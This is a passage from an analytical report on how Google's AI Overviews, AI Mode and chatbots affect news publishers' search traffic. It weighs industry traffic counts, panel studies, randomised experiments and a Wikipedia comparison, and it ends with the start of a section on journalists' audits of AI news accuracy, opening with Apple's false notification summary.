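Analytics companies count the visits that thousands of publishers' sites get from Google, and researchers have recorded what panels of volunteers do after each search. Both kinds of record cover far more than one publisher's figures, and neither depends on Google's cooperation. The counts show how much search traffic publishers have lost, and the panels show how people behave on results pages with and without an AI summary. In both, though, Google chose which searches got a summary, so something other than the summaries may explain a difference between two months or two groups of searches.

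### Arrivals from Google

The most widely quoted count comes from Chartbeat, which sells traffic-measuring software to publishers. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), an annual report from a journalism research centre at Oxford, used Chartbeat's records for 2,576 sites. Visits from Google's organic results fell by 33 per cent worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025. The fall was 38 per cent at the 797 American sites, so the others, most of them European, must together have lost less than a third.

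November 2024 is an awkward starting point because Americans elected a president that month. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, also reported a fall of only 21 per cent since May 2023. If the sites received 100 visits in May 2023, they received 79 in November 2025 and about 118 (79 ÷ 0.67) in November 2024. Nearly half of the one-year fall therefore only returned publishers to their May 2023 level.

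The later figures are worse, and the election explains less of the decline. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40 per cent between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's decline, according to *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). After falls of 20 and then 40 per cent, 48 of every 100 visits remain. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) adds that the decline in Discover also steepened, while growth came in direct visits, clicks between pages of the same site, and "dark social", the trade's name for visits from emails, apps and private messages that carry no record of where they began.

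Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reported Chartbeat data showing that search referrals fell over two years by 60 per cent at small publishers, 47 per cent at medium-sized ones and 22 per cent at large ones. Large publishers here are those with more than 100,000 pageviews a day, and all five of SPUR's founders presumably far exceed that. This may partly explain why Bateson and Levy sounded calmer about search than the owners of smaller sites.

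The Reuters Institute said it was unclear how much of the fall came from AI Overviews. Google had largely kept them off searches about hard news, and publishers that specialise in things like weather, TV guides and horoscopes were more likely to have suffered.

### Falls in other traffic

If AI summaries are taking readers, search traffic should fall faster than traffic from elsewhere. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that pageviews from Google Search across the company's network fell by 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025. Average weekly pageviews from all sources fell by only 6 per cent, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025. Chartbeat called the overall decline normal fluctuation after a year in which more than a billion people had voted.

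The biggest American news sites show a different pattern, with visits from search falling only a little faster than visits overall. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, used estimates from Similarweb, another company that sells traffic data, to analyse the 50 sites with the most visits in July 2026. Their monthly visits had fallen by 37 per cent in two years, from 4.9 billion to 3.1 billion. Visits from organic search had fallen by 42 per cent, and search's average share of traffic had slipped from 32 to 30 per cent. These figures imply that visits from everywhere except search also fell by about a third.

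A summary on a Google page cannot directly stop somebody who types in a newspaper's address, so much of this decline needs another explanation. The news itself is an obvious candidate, because in July 2024 a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Joe Biden left the presidential race. The same 50 sites had received 4 billion visits a year earlier, so the two-year comparison starts from a peak. Tobitt also says that audiences have been moving to social media and individual creators. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), formerly of the Telegraph, argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that direct visits and searches for publishers' own names had been collapsing for some time, and that AI is not the root cause.

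The two companies probably disagree about total traffic because they measure different things. Chartbeat counts pageviews on its clients' sites around the world, many of them small, while Tobitt's figures estimate visits to the largest American sites. A fall in total visits is weak evidence about the effect of AI, whatever the source. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported in June that the top 20 British news sites had lost 26 per cent of their traffic in a year, and blamed AI search. The figures came from Ipsos and covered all visits, so the fall includes visits lost because people had lost interest in the news.

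Search's share of traffic is also easy to misread. Rijo (2026) reports in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* that search engines supplied 12 per cent of North American publishers' pageviews in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21 per cent a year earlier. In Northern Europe the share fell from 19 to 13 per cent, and it rose in only one of ten regions, Africa. Southern (2026) cautioned in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a lower share alone does not show that search sent fewer pageviews, because the share also falls when other traffic grows. Chartbeat said total traffic across its network was steady. If that was true in North America, search sent publishers there roughly 40 per cent fewer pageviews.

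A steady share of traffic can also hide a loss. In an earlier Chartbeat series for 565 American and British publishers, search made up 19 per cent of traffic, little changed since 2019. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* explained that the series counted Discover as search, and that Discover had become the larger source of visits from Google.

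### What AI assistants send back

AI assistants replace very little of the lost traffic. Across the 50 American sites in Tobitt's analysis, generative AI tools supplied an average of 0.4 per cent of visits in July 2026. The New York Times got 0.2 per cent of its visits this way, up from 0.1 per cent a year earlier. Only Reuters (1.7 per cent) and The Hill (1.1 per cent) got more than 1 per cent. Tobitt, a trade journalist, did the analysis independently, but it relies on Similarweb's estimates. If the average holds for the group as a whole, AI tools sent these sites about 12 million visits a month, or about one for every fifty of the some 650 million monthly visits from search they had lost since July 2024.

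Data from Chartbeat, also a vendor, show a similar pattern. Pageviews from ChatGPT more than tripled during 2025, yet chatbots still accounted for less than 1 per cent of all pageviews. The Reuters Institute found that Google search sent publishers 500 times as many referrals as ChatGPT did, or 1,300 times as many with Google Discover included.

Growth rates on their own make this traffic look bigger than it is. Similarweb's *How GenAI Is Setting the Agenda for UK Publishers*, a page promoting one of the company's reports, says that ChatGPT referrals to British publishers rose 25-fold, with the Guardian in the lead. A rise from two visits a day to fifty would also be 25-fold. *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (Jarboe, 2026) describes another Similarweb estimate, that 95 per cent of ChatGPT's outbound clicks go to a handful of sites. If so, most newspapers are sharing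 the remaining 5 per cent.

All these counts may miss some visits. When someone follows a link in an assistant's app and the app doesn't pass on the source, the visit may be counted as dark social, a category that also includes visits from emails and private messages. Dark social grew from about 7 per cent of traffic in Chartbeat's network in 2024 to 10 per cent in January 2026, but it is unknown how much of that growth came from assistants.

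Assistants can also reduce visits to publishers by leading people to search less. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a working paper by Nicolas Padilla and three other marketing researchers, who used the desktop browsing records of over a million Americans from 2022 and 2023. They compared 2,041 people who had begun using a chatbot every week with people who started doing so later. The new users searched as much as before for about twenty weeks, then searched less, and the fall reached 21.7 per cent of their earlier average. Searches containing question words dropped sharply, while searches for a named website held steady.

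In this study, visits to the 500 biggest sites did not decline significantly, but traffic to the millions of small sites that together make up the bottom quarter of browsing fell by 41.8 per cent. The comparison with later adopters makes the result more convincing than a simple before-and-after, but people chose when to start using chatbots and may have changed other habits at the same time. The data are also from the first year of chatbots, when the tools were much worse. Readers lost to chatbots never reach a results page, so the loss would reduce Chartbeat's counts but would not appear in a comparison of Google pages with and without summaries.

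### Estimates of zero-click searches

In the first four months of 2026, 68.01 per cent of Google searches in the United States ended without a click, according to SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026). The figure for 2024 was 60.45 per cent. SparkToro, which sells audience research software, made the new estimate from Similarweb's panel of desktop and mobile users.

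The method is too imprecise to justify two decimal places. SparkToro assumed two-thirds of searches happen on phones. On mobile devices it treated a search as over after ten seconds of inactivity, so someone who read a summary for fifteen seconds and then opened an article would apparently count as a zero-click searcher. SparkToro also left out Google's own search app, where it expects even fewer clicks.

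The comparison with 2024 is even less reliable, because those figures came from a different company's panel. SparkToro describes the chart as "a bit of apples and oranges". In the post, SparkToro also reports that the share of searches with a click fell by 9.5 points while the share without one rose by only 7.5, although the two changes should be equal.

Repeat searches complicate the estimate further because SparkToro does not count a follow-up search as a click. If someone types a question, rewords it twice and then opens an article, two of the three searches are zero-click, yet the publisher has lost nothing. The share of searches that led to another search rose by 7.2 points between the two studies, which is most of the overall increase in zero-click searches, and some of those people will have clicked on something in their next search.

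SparkToro thinks that AI Overviews "almost certainly" drove the change. It says that they appear on more than 20 per cent of searches and reduce clicks by nearly 60 per cent when they do. If those searches would otherwise have led to a click about 40 per cent of the time, like the average search in 2024, the effect would be:

0.20 × 0.40 × 0.60 ≈ 0.05

That is about five points of the 7.5-point rise, and less if the searches that get summaries were unlikely to produce many clicks anyway. The trend also began before the summaries, as SparkToro's figure was about 45 per cent in 2016 and 49 per cent in 2019. Search Engine Journal noted that the estimate counts clicks per search, so it does not contradict Reid's claim about total clicks.

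### The Pew panel

Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, gathered more direct evidence of whether readers click. For its *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, 900 US adults let an app record every web address they visited that March. They made 68,879 different Google searches. The app did not capture what the results pages looked like, so Pew ran the same searches again between 7 and 17 April and found that about 18 per cent produced an AI Overview.

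| What the person did next | Page with a summary | Page without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Even counting clicks on cited sources, people clicked through from 9 per cent of pages with a summary, compared with 15 per cent of pages without one. On both kinds of page, most people did not click on anything in the results.

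The study's obvious weakness is that Pew reran the searches weeks later. Some searches that produced a summary in April would not have produced one in March, and vice versa. If those mistakes were random, they would have put some searches in the wrong group and made the gap Pew recorded smaller than the true one. If Google was adding summaries to particular kinds of search in those weeks, the error could go in either direction. Pew also collected only the first three sources in each summary, so it may have missed a few clicks on the others. A further problem for news publishers is that news sites made up just 5 per cent of the links in both summaries and ordinary results, so the study is mostly about people looking for something other than news.

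### How selection can produce the gap

Pew's comparison has the same weakness as MailOnline's figures, because Google puts summaries mainly on certain kinds of search. In Pew's data, summaries appeared on 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word and 53 per cent of those with ten words or more, but on only 8 per cent of those with one or two words.

An invented example shows how much difference this alone could make. Suppose people make 10,000 searches, and summaries have no effect on clicking. People who ask quick questions click 6 per cent of the time and everyone else clicks 16 per cent of the time, but Google puts most of its summaries on the quick questions.

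| | Quick questions (6% click) | Other searches (16% click) | Total clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pages with a summary | 1,600 searches, 96 clicks | 400 searches, 64 clicks | 160 | 8% |
| 8,000 pages without | 800 searches, 48 clicks | 7,200 searches, 1,152 clicks | 1,200 | 15% |

The click rates match Pew's, but the summaries have not reduced clicks. The gap in click rates between pages with and without summaries disappears when similar questions are compared. Among quick questions, people click 6 per cent of the time on both kinds of page.

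Four of Pew's own researchers later made a comparison of this sort in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). They used the same 900 adults, month and 68,879 searches, so their paper is a stricter analysis of the original data rather than independent confirmation. They fitted a statistical model to 91,121 visits to results pages by 647 of the panellists. The model controls for whether the search began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how many words it had. It also gives each person a separate baseline, so that a few people who rarely click on anything cannot create the gap.

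The gap in clicks remained after the controls. The coefficient for the presence of a summary was −0.68 in log-odds, so a summary multiplied the odds of a click by e^−0.68, or about 0.51. The raw percentages give almost the same ratio, 0.49. The odds of ending the session were about 1.6 times as high when there was a summary, and this difference also remained after the controls. So the wording of the searches does not explain Pew's result the way it explains the invented one.

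The model also allows the gap to vary with the wording of the search. The halving strictly applies to very short searches that are not questions, and the gap shrinks as searches get longer. If length enters the model as a plain count of words, the coefficients for a ten-word question with a noun and a verb add up to about −0.24, or odds only a fifth lower. Of the three adjustments, only the one for length is statistically significant, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But long questions are the searches most likely to get a summary, and applying "half as many clicks" from the paper's main coefficient to them may overstate the difference.

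The controls also capture little about why somebody was searching. "What time does the match start" and "what went wrong in the second half" begin with the same word and are about the same length. A summary can answer the first, for which few people would have clicked a link anyway, while the second is a request for a match report. If Google tends to summarise the first kind, the model's estimate of clicks lost to summaries would still include clicks that were never going to happen. Chapekis and colleagues say that they cannot make causal claims from observational data. No list of controls would entirely remove the problem, but showing the summary to people at random would.

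### From results pages to publishers' losses

How much a newspaper loses also depends on how often summaries appear, and estimates of that vary widely. The Reuters Institute reported them on about 10 per cent of American search results, Pew found them on 18 per cent in spring 2025, and Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, gives a figure of more than 60 per cent. The estimates differ partly because they date from different times and partly because they use different searches, since long questions produce far more summaries than the searches people typically type.

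If summaries caused the whole of Pew's gap, they would cut clicks by 40 per cent where they appear (from 15 to 9 per cent of visits). Publishers would then lose 4 per cent of their clicks from search at a prevalence of 10 per cent, and 7 per cent at a prevalence of 18 per cent. With Interface's prevalence of 60 per cent and SparkToro's larger effect, the loss would be 36 per cent, close to the whole fall that Chartbeat recorded at American sites. Summaries could therefore account for nearly all of that fall or hardly any of it, depending on which published figures are used.

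Click rates also change for reasons unrelated to a summary on the page. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that on the sites it has data for, the organic click-through rate for searches without an AI Overview fell by 41 per cent between September 2024 and September 2025. The UCLA article calls the cause unclear, though people may have grown used to getting answers elsewhere, or other features may have pushed the links further down. In the first two months of 2026, the rate for searches with an Overview rebounded by 85 per cent, according to Seer Interactive's *Search Engine Land and Other Search Pubs Cite Seer's 2026 CTR AIO* (2026). The rebound began from a very low level, which the agency had earlier put at 0.61 per cent, but a study that ended in December would have missed it.

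Publishers' other sources of readers were changing over the same period. The Reuters Institute reported that referrals to news sites fell by 43 per cent from Facebook and 46 per cent from X in three years. People who used to see part of a story on social media and then search for the rest may now do neither. Google also keeps changing how it ranks pages. PPC Land reported that an update in December 2025 badly damaged news sites' traffic from Discover.

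## Experiments on whether AI summaries cause the loss of clicks

Google chooses which searches show AI Overviews, so isolating their effect on clicks requires an experiment that randomly assigns who sees them. Google ran one, but the CMA removed the size of the effect from its published account.

The lack of public evidence has already hurt publishers in court. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the American judge who found that Google had illegally monopolised search, declined to give publishers a way to keep their work out of its AI products. No publisher had testified, and the judge wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that a field experiment now provides that evidence. Two researchers ran it, Saharsh Agarwal at the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen at Carnegie Mellon University.

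### How the experiment worked

Agarwal and Sen (2026) had no access to Google's systems, so for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* they wrote a Chrome browser extension that altered the results pages on people's own computers.

1. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Volunteers had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer that they used for more than filling in surveys.
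2. The extension checked each person's browsing history for the previous 20 days and turned away anyone who had rarely used Google or the web. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening survey, 1,065 remained, PPC Land reported. The researchers also excluded 19 people who worked for Google rating search results.
3. Software randomly assigned 396 people to ordinary Google, 374 to Google without AI Overviews, and 295 to AI Mode for every search.
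4. For the 374, the extension removed each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to close the gap. It also recorded that Google had meant to show one.
5. The extension recorded searches and clicks for two weeks per person, after which participants answered a survey about their experience of search.

Because the extension logged the summaries it removed, Agarwal and Sen could compare searches that triggered a summary people saw with searches that triggered one the extension removed. Pew's researchers could not make this comparison. The remaining searches, which triggered no summary, served as a placebo test. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so a difference in clicks there would have meant that something other than the summaries was affecting clicks.

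More than 95 per cent of people in the two main groups said they had noticed no change to their search pages or were not sure. This matters because people who know what an experiment is about may behave differently.

Agarwal and Sen had hoped for about 1,500 participants, according to *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the public plan they registered before collecting data. They calculated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks, so the smaller sample is not a problem for the main result. It does limit what the experiment can show about particular kinds of search.

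### The effect on clicks

The researchers published a first draft in April 2026 and a revision, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, in June, with nearly the same results. All the figures below are for searches that triggered an AI Overview.

| | Summary shown | Summary hidden | Effect of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, April draft | 0.38 | 0.61 | −38% |
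| Organic clicks per search, June revision | 0.37 | 0.62 | −39.8% |
| Zero-click searches, April draft | 72% | 54% | +33% |
| Zero-click searches, June revision | 73% | 54% | +34.5% |

The count includes clicks on sources cited in the summary, so the fall is a net loss to outside websites. In the June version, summaries reduced clicks by 25 per 100 searches but increased searches without a click by only 19 per 100. At least six of the lost clicks must therefore have been second or later clicks from the same search.

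On searches that triggered no summary, people in the ordinary group made 0.63 clicks per search and people whose extension hid summaries made 0.66, a difference small enough to be chance. With the summaries hidden, people clicked almost as often on the searches Google had chosen to summarise (0.61) as on the rest (0.66), so Google was apparently not selecting searches that nobody would have clicked from. Within the ordinary group, people made 40 per cent fewer clicks on searches with a summary than on those without (0.38 against 0.63), which is very close to the effect the experiment measured. Selection may therefore explain little of the gap of the same size in Pew's panel, although Pew counted clicks differently.

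Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 per cent of them. There, people made 0.32 clicks per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. PPC Land reports this as an 88 per cent increase when the summary is removed. That is equivalent to a 47 per cent fall when the summary is present, so the 88 per cent is not comparable with DMG Media's "89 per cent". Summaries lower on the page had no measurable effect (0.68 clicks against 0.69). As Agarwal and Sen point out, Google chose the positions, and the searches that get a lower summary may be of a different kind, so these results do not show that moving summaries down would restore the clicks.

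The top-ranked link lost the most clicks. When a summary appeared above it, people clicked it 0.12 times per search instead of 0.23, a fall of about half. That is a serious loss for a site that ranks first, but smaller than MailOnline's two-thirds or the 79 per cent that Authoritas estimated.

According to PPC Land's account of the revision, the effect was large for informational searches, which made up 71 per cent of the total. For searches for a particular website or a purchase, the researchers could not distinguish it from zero, though they had far fewer of these. The April draft also found larger losses among people over 37 and among those who felt comfortable with AI tools. The evidence for both differences is weak, but if the second is real, the effect could grow as more people get used to AI.

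People in both groups clicked on advertisements about 0.02 times per search. Google's summaries therefore reduced clicks to other websites without detectably reducing clicks on its own advertisements. But with so few advertising clicks, the experiment could easily have missed a small change.

Links inside the summaries made up for little of the loss. Agarwal and Sen attribute about 8 per cent of all clicks to these links. A newspaper that opted out of the summaries would therefore lose few clicks, but it would probably regain few, because the summary would stay on the page.

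### Visit quality and user satisfaction

Google has responded to complaints about lost clicks by saying that the remaining clicks are better. Reid wrote in 2025 that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks" to websites than a year earlier. If the remaining clicks are better because AI Overviews mainly eliminate brief visits, hiding the summaries should bring those visits back and lower the average quality.

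In the June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested this by measuring how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, and how long they stayed. None of the three measures differed meaningfully between people who saw summaries and people who did not.

Suppose, for illustration, that 7 of the 37 clicks per 100 searches with a summary, or 19 per cent, led to a visit of less than ten seconds. If the 25 extra clicks without a summary had all led to such visits, the share would have been 32 out of 62, or 52 per cent. An experiment of this size would probably have detected a difference that large. It might have missed a modest one, and time on a page is difficult to measure, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that publishers lost mostly worthless visits.

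Google has also claimed that clicks from within AI Overviews are of higher quality. The experiment cannot settle this because too few people clicked the cited links for the researchers to study them separately. Sen said in an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that Google might be measuring something the extension could not observe, such as later purchases. Sen added that the researchers would gladly consider any data Google provided but had not seen any.

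The survey found no benefit to users either. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it almost identically, with satisfaction around 4 out of 5. The headline on Radsch's article, that AI Overviews "give users nothing", overstates this evidence. Agarwal told Seufert that people might not remember a small gain in convenience two weeks after a search. The survey also did not measure speed, another possible benefit. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task, with accuracy similar to that of traditional search when the model was right.

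A second group of researchers, Stephanie Wang and four colleagues, has since reported experimental evidence and also concluded that AI in search reduces visits to publishers without improving the user's experience, according to *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026).

### AI Mode

The 295 people whom Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode clicked even less, about 0.36 times per search against 0.53 in the ordinary group. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, mainly because many people avoided AI Mode by removing the extension or installing another that forced Google to show plain links. Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people stay in them. Those who left may have been the people who most wanted links, in which case the rest would have clicked less than average even without AI Mode.

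What counts as a search in AI Mode is also unclear, because people ask follow-up questions there. Agarwal and Sen counted each conversation as one search and credited it with every click that followed, which would tend to make AI Mode look better for publishers than it is. The two problems bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

People who stayed rated AI Mode more than a point lower on both satisfaction and quality of information than the ordinary group rated Google. This at least shows that the survey could detect a large change in experience. But the extension made them use AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to reach a familiar website. People who choose AI Mode for a complicated question may well like it more.

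### From one search to all traffic

A fall of 38 or 40 per cent applies only to searches with a summary. To find the loss across all searches, it has to be combined with the trigger rate, the share of searches on which Google shows one. In the April draft this was 42 per cent. Out of every 100 searches, 42 would therefore get a summary and 58 would not, with 0.63 clicks on each of the latter:

without summaries: (42 × 0.61) + (58 × 0.63) ≈ 62.2 clicks

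with summaries: (42 × 0.38) + (58 × 0.63) ≈ 52.5 clicks

The loss is 9.7 clicks out of 62.2, or about 16 per cent. Using the June figures makes almost no difference. Across all searches, Agarwal and Sen recorded an average of 0.52 clicks with summaries and 0.64 without. That is a slightly larger fall of 19 per cent, but it includes the chance difference on pages where the extension did nothing.

This calculation assumes that people search equally often with and without summaries. Google says that AI Overviews lead people to search more, and if they searched about 18 per cent more, total clicks would not fall. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change. People averaged 98 searches in two weeks with summaries and 93 without. The standard error in the draft gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 22 more searches with summaries to 12 fewer, so the search counts alone do not rule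 out a rise big enough to cancel the loss of clicks.

Total clicks per person are a more direct test, because they already reflect any change in how often people search. Among those who stayed in the experiment for the full two weeks, people who saw summaries made about 51 organic clicks, compared with about 60 for those who did not. This 15 per cent difference is close to the calculated fall. Most of it came from searches that triggered a summary, where the difference (16 clicks against 23.5) is much too large to be due to chance.

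Two weeks may still be too short to show changes in habit. Someone who has learned over a year to ask Google more questions will not necessarily stop when the summaries disappear for two weeks. After the main experiment, the researchers swapped the groups, hiding the summaries from people who had been seeing them and restoring them for the others. About 60 per cent of participants had kept the extension, and Sen said the results were consistent. That consistency makes it less likely that the original result was due to chance, but it is little evidence about slow changes in habit. Sen suggested people might learn to scroll past the summaries, which would help publishers, or Google might move towards something like AI Mode, which would hurt them.

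The experiment also left out phones, where most searches may now take place. The effect could be larger there because a summary fills more of a small screen, though MailOnline's own figures showed similar falls on phones and computers.

Even so, 16 per cent is less than half of the 38 per cent fall in search traffic that Chartbeat recorded at American publishers over one year, and some of the damage from summaries would have come before that year. Unless AI Overviews hurt news publishers much more than other websites, something else must have contributed to the fall.

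### How often news searches get a summary

News publishers could be hurt more or less than other websites, because the loss depends heavily on which searches bring them readers. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected Google's trending searches every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and automatically ran all 55,393 of them. Google showed a summary for 64.7 per cent of the questions, 9.5 per cent of the other searches and 13.7 per cent overall.

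It also varied widely by subject. The last column of this table applies the clicks per search from Agarwal and Sen's April draft to several trigger rates.

| Kind of search | Share with a summary | Implied fall in clicks from all such searches |
|---|---|---|
| Trending, politics | 7.5% | 3% |
| Trending, all subjects | 13.7% | 5% |
| Trending, business and finance | 26.2% | 10% |
| All searches in the experiment | 42% | 16% |
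| Trending, questions | 64.7% | 24% |

On these figures, a newspaper that relied on explanatory articles would lose about a quarter of its clicks to AI Overviews, while one whose search traffic came entirely from people looking up politicians would lose hardly any. The founders of SPUR all publish both explanatory articles and articles about politicians, but none has made public the mix of searches that brings people to its site.

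Trending searches are a better guide to news than the searches of people on Prolific, but still an imperfect one. Just over half of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran were about sport. The researchers also gave every search equal weight, however many people had typed it, and ran them all from one location in Virginia. Aral, Li and Zuo found summaries on 67 per cent of the searches in a list they had compiled themselves, according to Agarwal and Sen. The choice of searches can evidently change the measured share with summaries by a factor of five.

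Google says it withholds summaries on sensitive and rapidly evolving topics, which fits the low rate for politics. But it does not withhold them on every big story. Xu and colleagues found summaries on 32.1 per cent of trending searches on 2 April, when NASA launched its Artemis II mission. That is more than twice the average.

The table is also based on the assumption that a summary reduces clicks by the same share on news searches as on other searches. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to all kinds of website and did not report a separate result for news. For a story that can be summed up in a sentence, such as an actress leaving a television drama, the loss could be well above 40 per cent. For a long investigation, the summary might encourage people to read the article. Nobody has published a randomised test of AI Overviews on news searches alone.

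### The comparison of Wikipedia's language editions

Real traffic to Wikipedia provides a check on the experiment. Google gave AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024 but did not make them a standard part of search in Germany or France until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to compare traffic to English articles with traffic to their German and French versions from December 2023 to December 2024. It matches about 500,000 English articles with German versions and 530,000 with French ones.

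They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. In the German comparison, the average English article received 4,222 visits a month from search engines before May 2024 and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7 per cent. But visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, and hardly any of those readers could have seen an AI Overview. Dividing one change by the other leaves the part specific to English:

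(3,559 ÷ 4,222) ÷ (557 ÷ 624) ≈ 0.945

English articles therefore lost about 5.5 per cent of their search traffic relative to German articles and 4.8 per cent relative to French ones. Together, these estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia each month. German traffic fell by about two-thirds as much as English traffic, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading.

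Some papers, including the one by Xu and colleagues, still cite a much larger effect of about 15 per cent. The October 2026 version replaces that figure with these smaller estimates.

The method assumes that, without AI Overviews, search traffic to the English and European versions would have changed in the same proportion. Other events could break this assumption. If English speakers took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did in 2024, for instance, some of the visits lost to ChatGPT would be wrongly attributed to AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant difference in trend before May. They also tested how much traffic to the two editions could have diverged for other reasons after May without overturning the result. The margin is fairly narrow, at 40 per cent of the largest divergence seen before May for German and 35 per cent for French.

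The estimated loss also depends on the comparison group. The English articles lost 16.5 per cent relative to Japanese articles, over a shorter period. The researchers treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese edition's audience is so different. Southern (2026) reported in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the study's measure of referrals.

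Wikipedia's fall of 5 per cent is not directly comparable with Agarwal and Sen's 40 per cent, because it covers all search traffic, including searches without a summary and readers in countries that did not yet have summaries. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits fell by about 13 per cent (5.1 ÷ 0.4), which is not far from the 16 per cent calculated from the experiment. The figure for Americans would be lower if readers elsewhere contributed to the loss, as some probably did when Google extended the summaries to more countries later in 2024.

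Wikipedia is probably easier to replace than a newspaper, since many people visit it for a single fact. It is also one of the sources that AI Overviews cite most often, but those links did not prevent the loss. Reddit, the discussion site, seems to have fared differently. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found more comments and more people commenting there after AI Overviews were introduced. Comments do not measure visits, but people who want to join a discussion cannot do so from a summary.

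### Searches that move to ChatGPT

Experiments on Google's pages miss people who have stopped using Google. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions included a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1 per cent of Google searches. The difference overstates what publishers lose when someone switches to ChatGPT, because many ChatGPT sessions, such as those for drafting emails or solving equations, would never have involved a website.

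Households that started using ChatGPT searched more for the first few weeks and then less. After about five months, their use of ordinary search engines was 39 per cent below its earlier level. But the households chose when to start, as in the earlier browsing study by Padilla and colleagues.

On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account, which allowed something closer to an experiment. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that used Google's Gemini. The ChatGPT households used ChatGPT more afterwards. Their use of search engines did not detectably change overall, but it fell by 36 per cent among those who had searched relatively little before. This is some evidence that a chatbot with web search replaces ordinary searches, but only for part of the population, and the study does not show how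 many of the lost searches would have led to a news site.

### An experiment at the Washington Post

The closest thing to an experiment on news is a test that the Washington Post ran on its own website before launching an AI search feature. The test included 37,561 readers and ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. When readers searched the site, some saw the usual list of articles. Others saw an AI answer citing up to five Post articles, with the same list below it.

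Readers who got AI answers read 18 per cent less per search, counting only the articles they opened. They also searched 29 per cent more often, which more than made up the difference:

0.82 × 1.29 ≈ 1.06

Each reader therefore consumed about 6 per cent more of the Post's articles in total. Google claims the same pattern for its own summaries, with fewer clicks per search but more searching, and the result shows that this can happen with news.

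The result does not transfer easily to Google, because everyone in the experiment had already come to the Post, and every link, in the answer or below it, led to another Post article. When a reader asked a follow-up question, the Post got another chance at a click. Lee and colleagues point out that on Google, the next search may send the reader to a rival or keep them on the results page. Agarwal and Sen also found no clear sign that Google's summaries made people search more.

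Cited links also replaced far more of the lost clicks at the Post than at Google. At the Post, the share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, but clicks on articles cited in the answer offset 14 of those points. Perhaps this is because the Post's readers already trusted the source, or because the Post designed its answers to lead people to its articles.

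## Journalists' audits of how AI assistants report the news

Software can count clicks, but measuring misreporting requires a person to read each AI answer, check it against the facts and judge how serious its mistakes are. In the largest such studies, journalists at public broadcasters, including the BBC, did this work. The BBC made its best-known complaint before it had published any such study, and that complaint was about a phone rather than a chatbot.

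### Apple's false headlines

In December 2024 Apple brought Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its newest iPhones, to the UK. One feature condensed several alerts from an app into a single notification. That same week, a notification marked "BBC News" read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", followed by items on Syria and South Korea. Mangione, the man arrested over the murder of the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The other two items were accurate.

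The BBC asked Apple to "fix the problem" and said its audiences had to be able to trust anything that appeared in its name, including notifications, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. Apple declined to comment.

The case is unusually simple because Apple's feature only had to shorten what the publisher had sent, without searching the web or choosing between pages. The feature seems to have made a similar mistake that November, shortening a New York Times report on the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested", though BBC News could not verify the screenshot.

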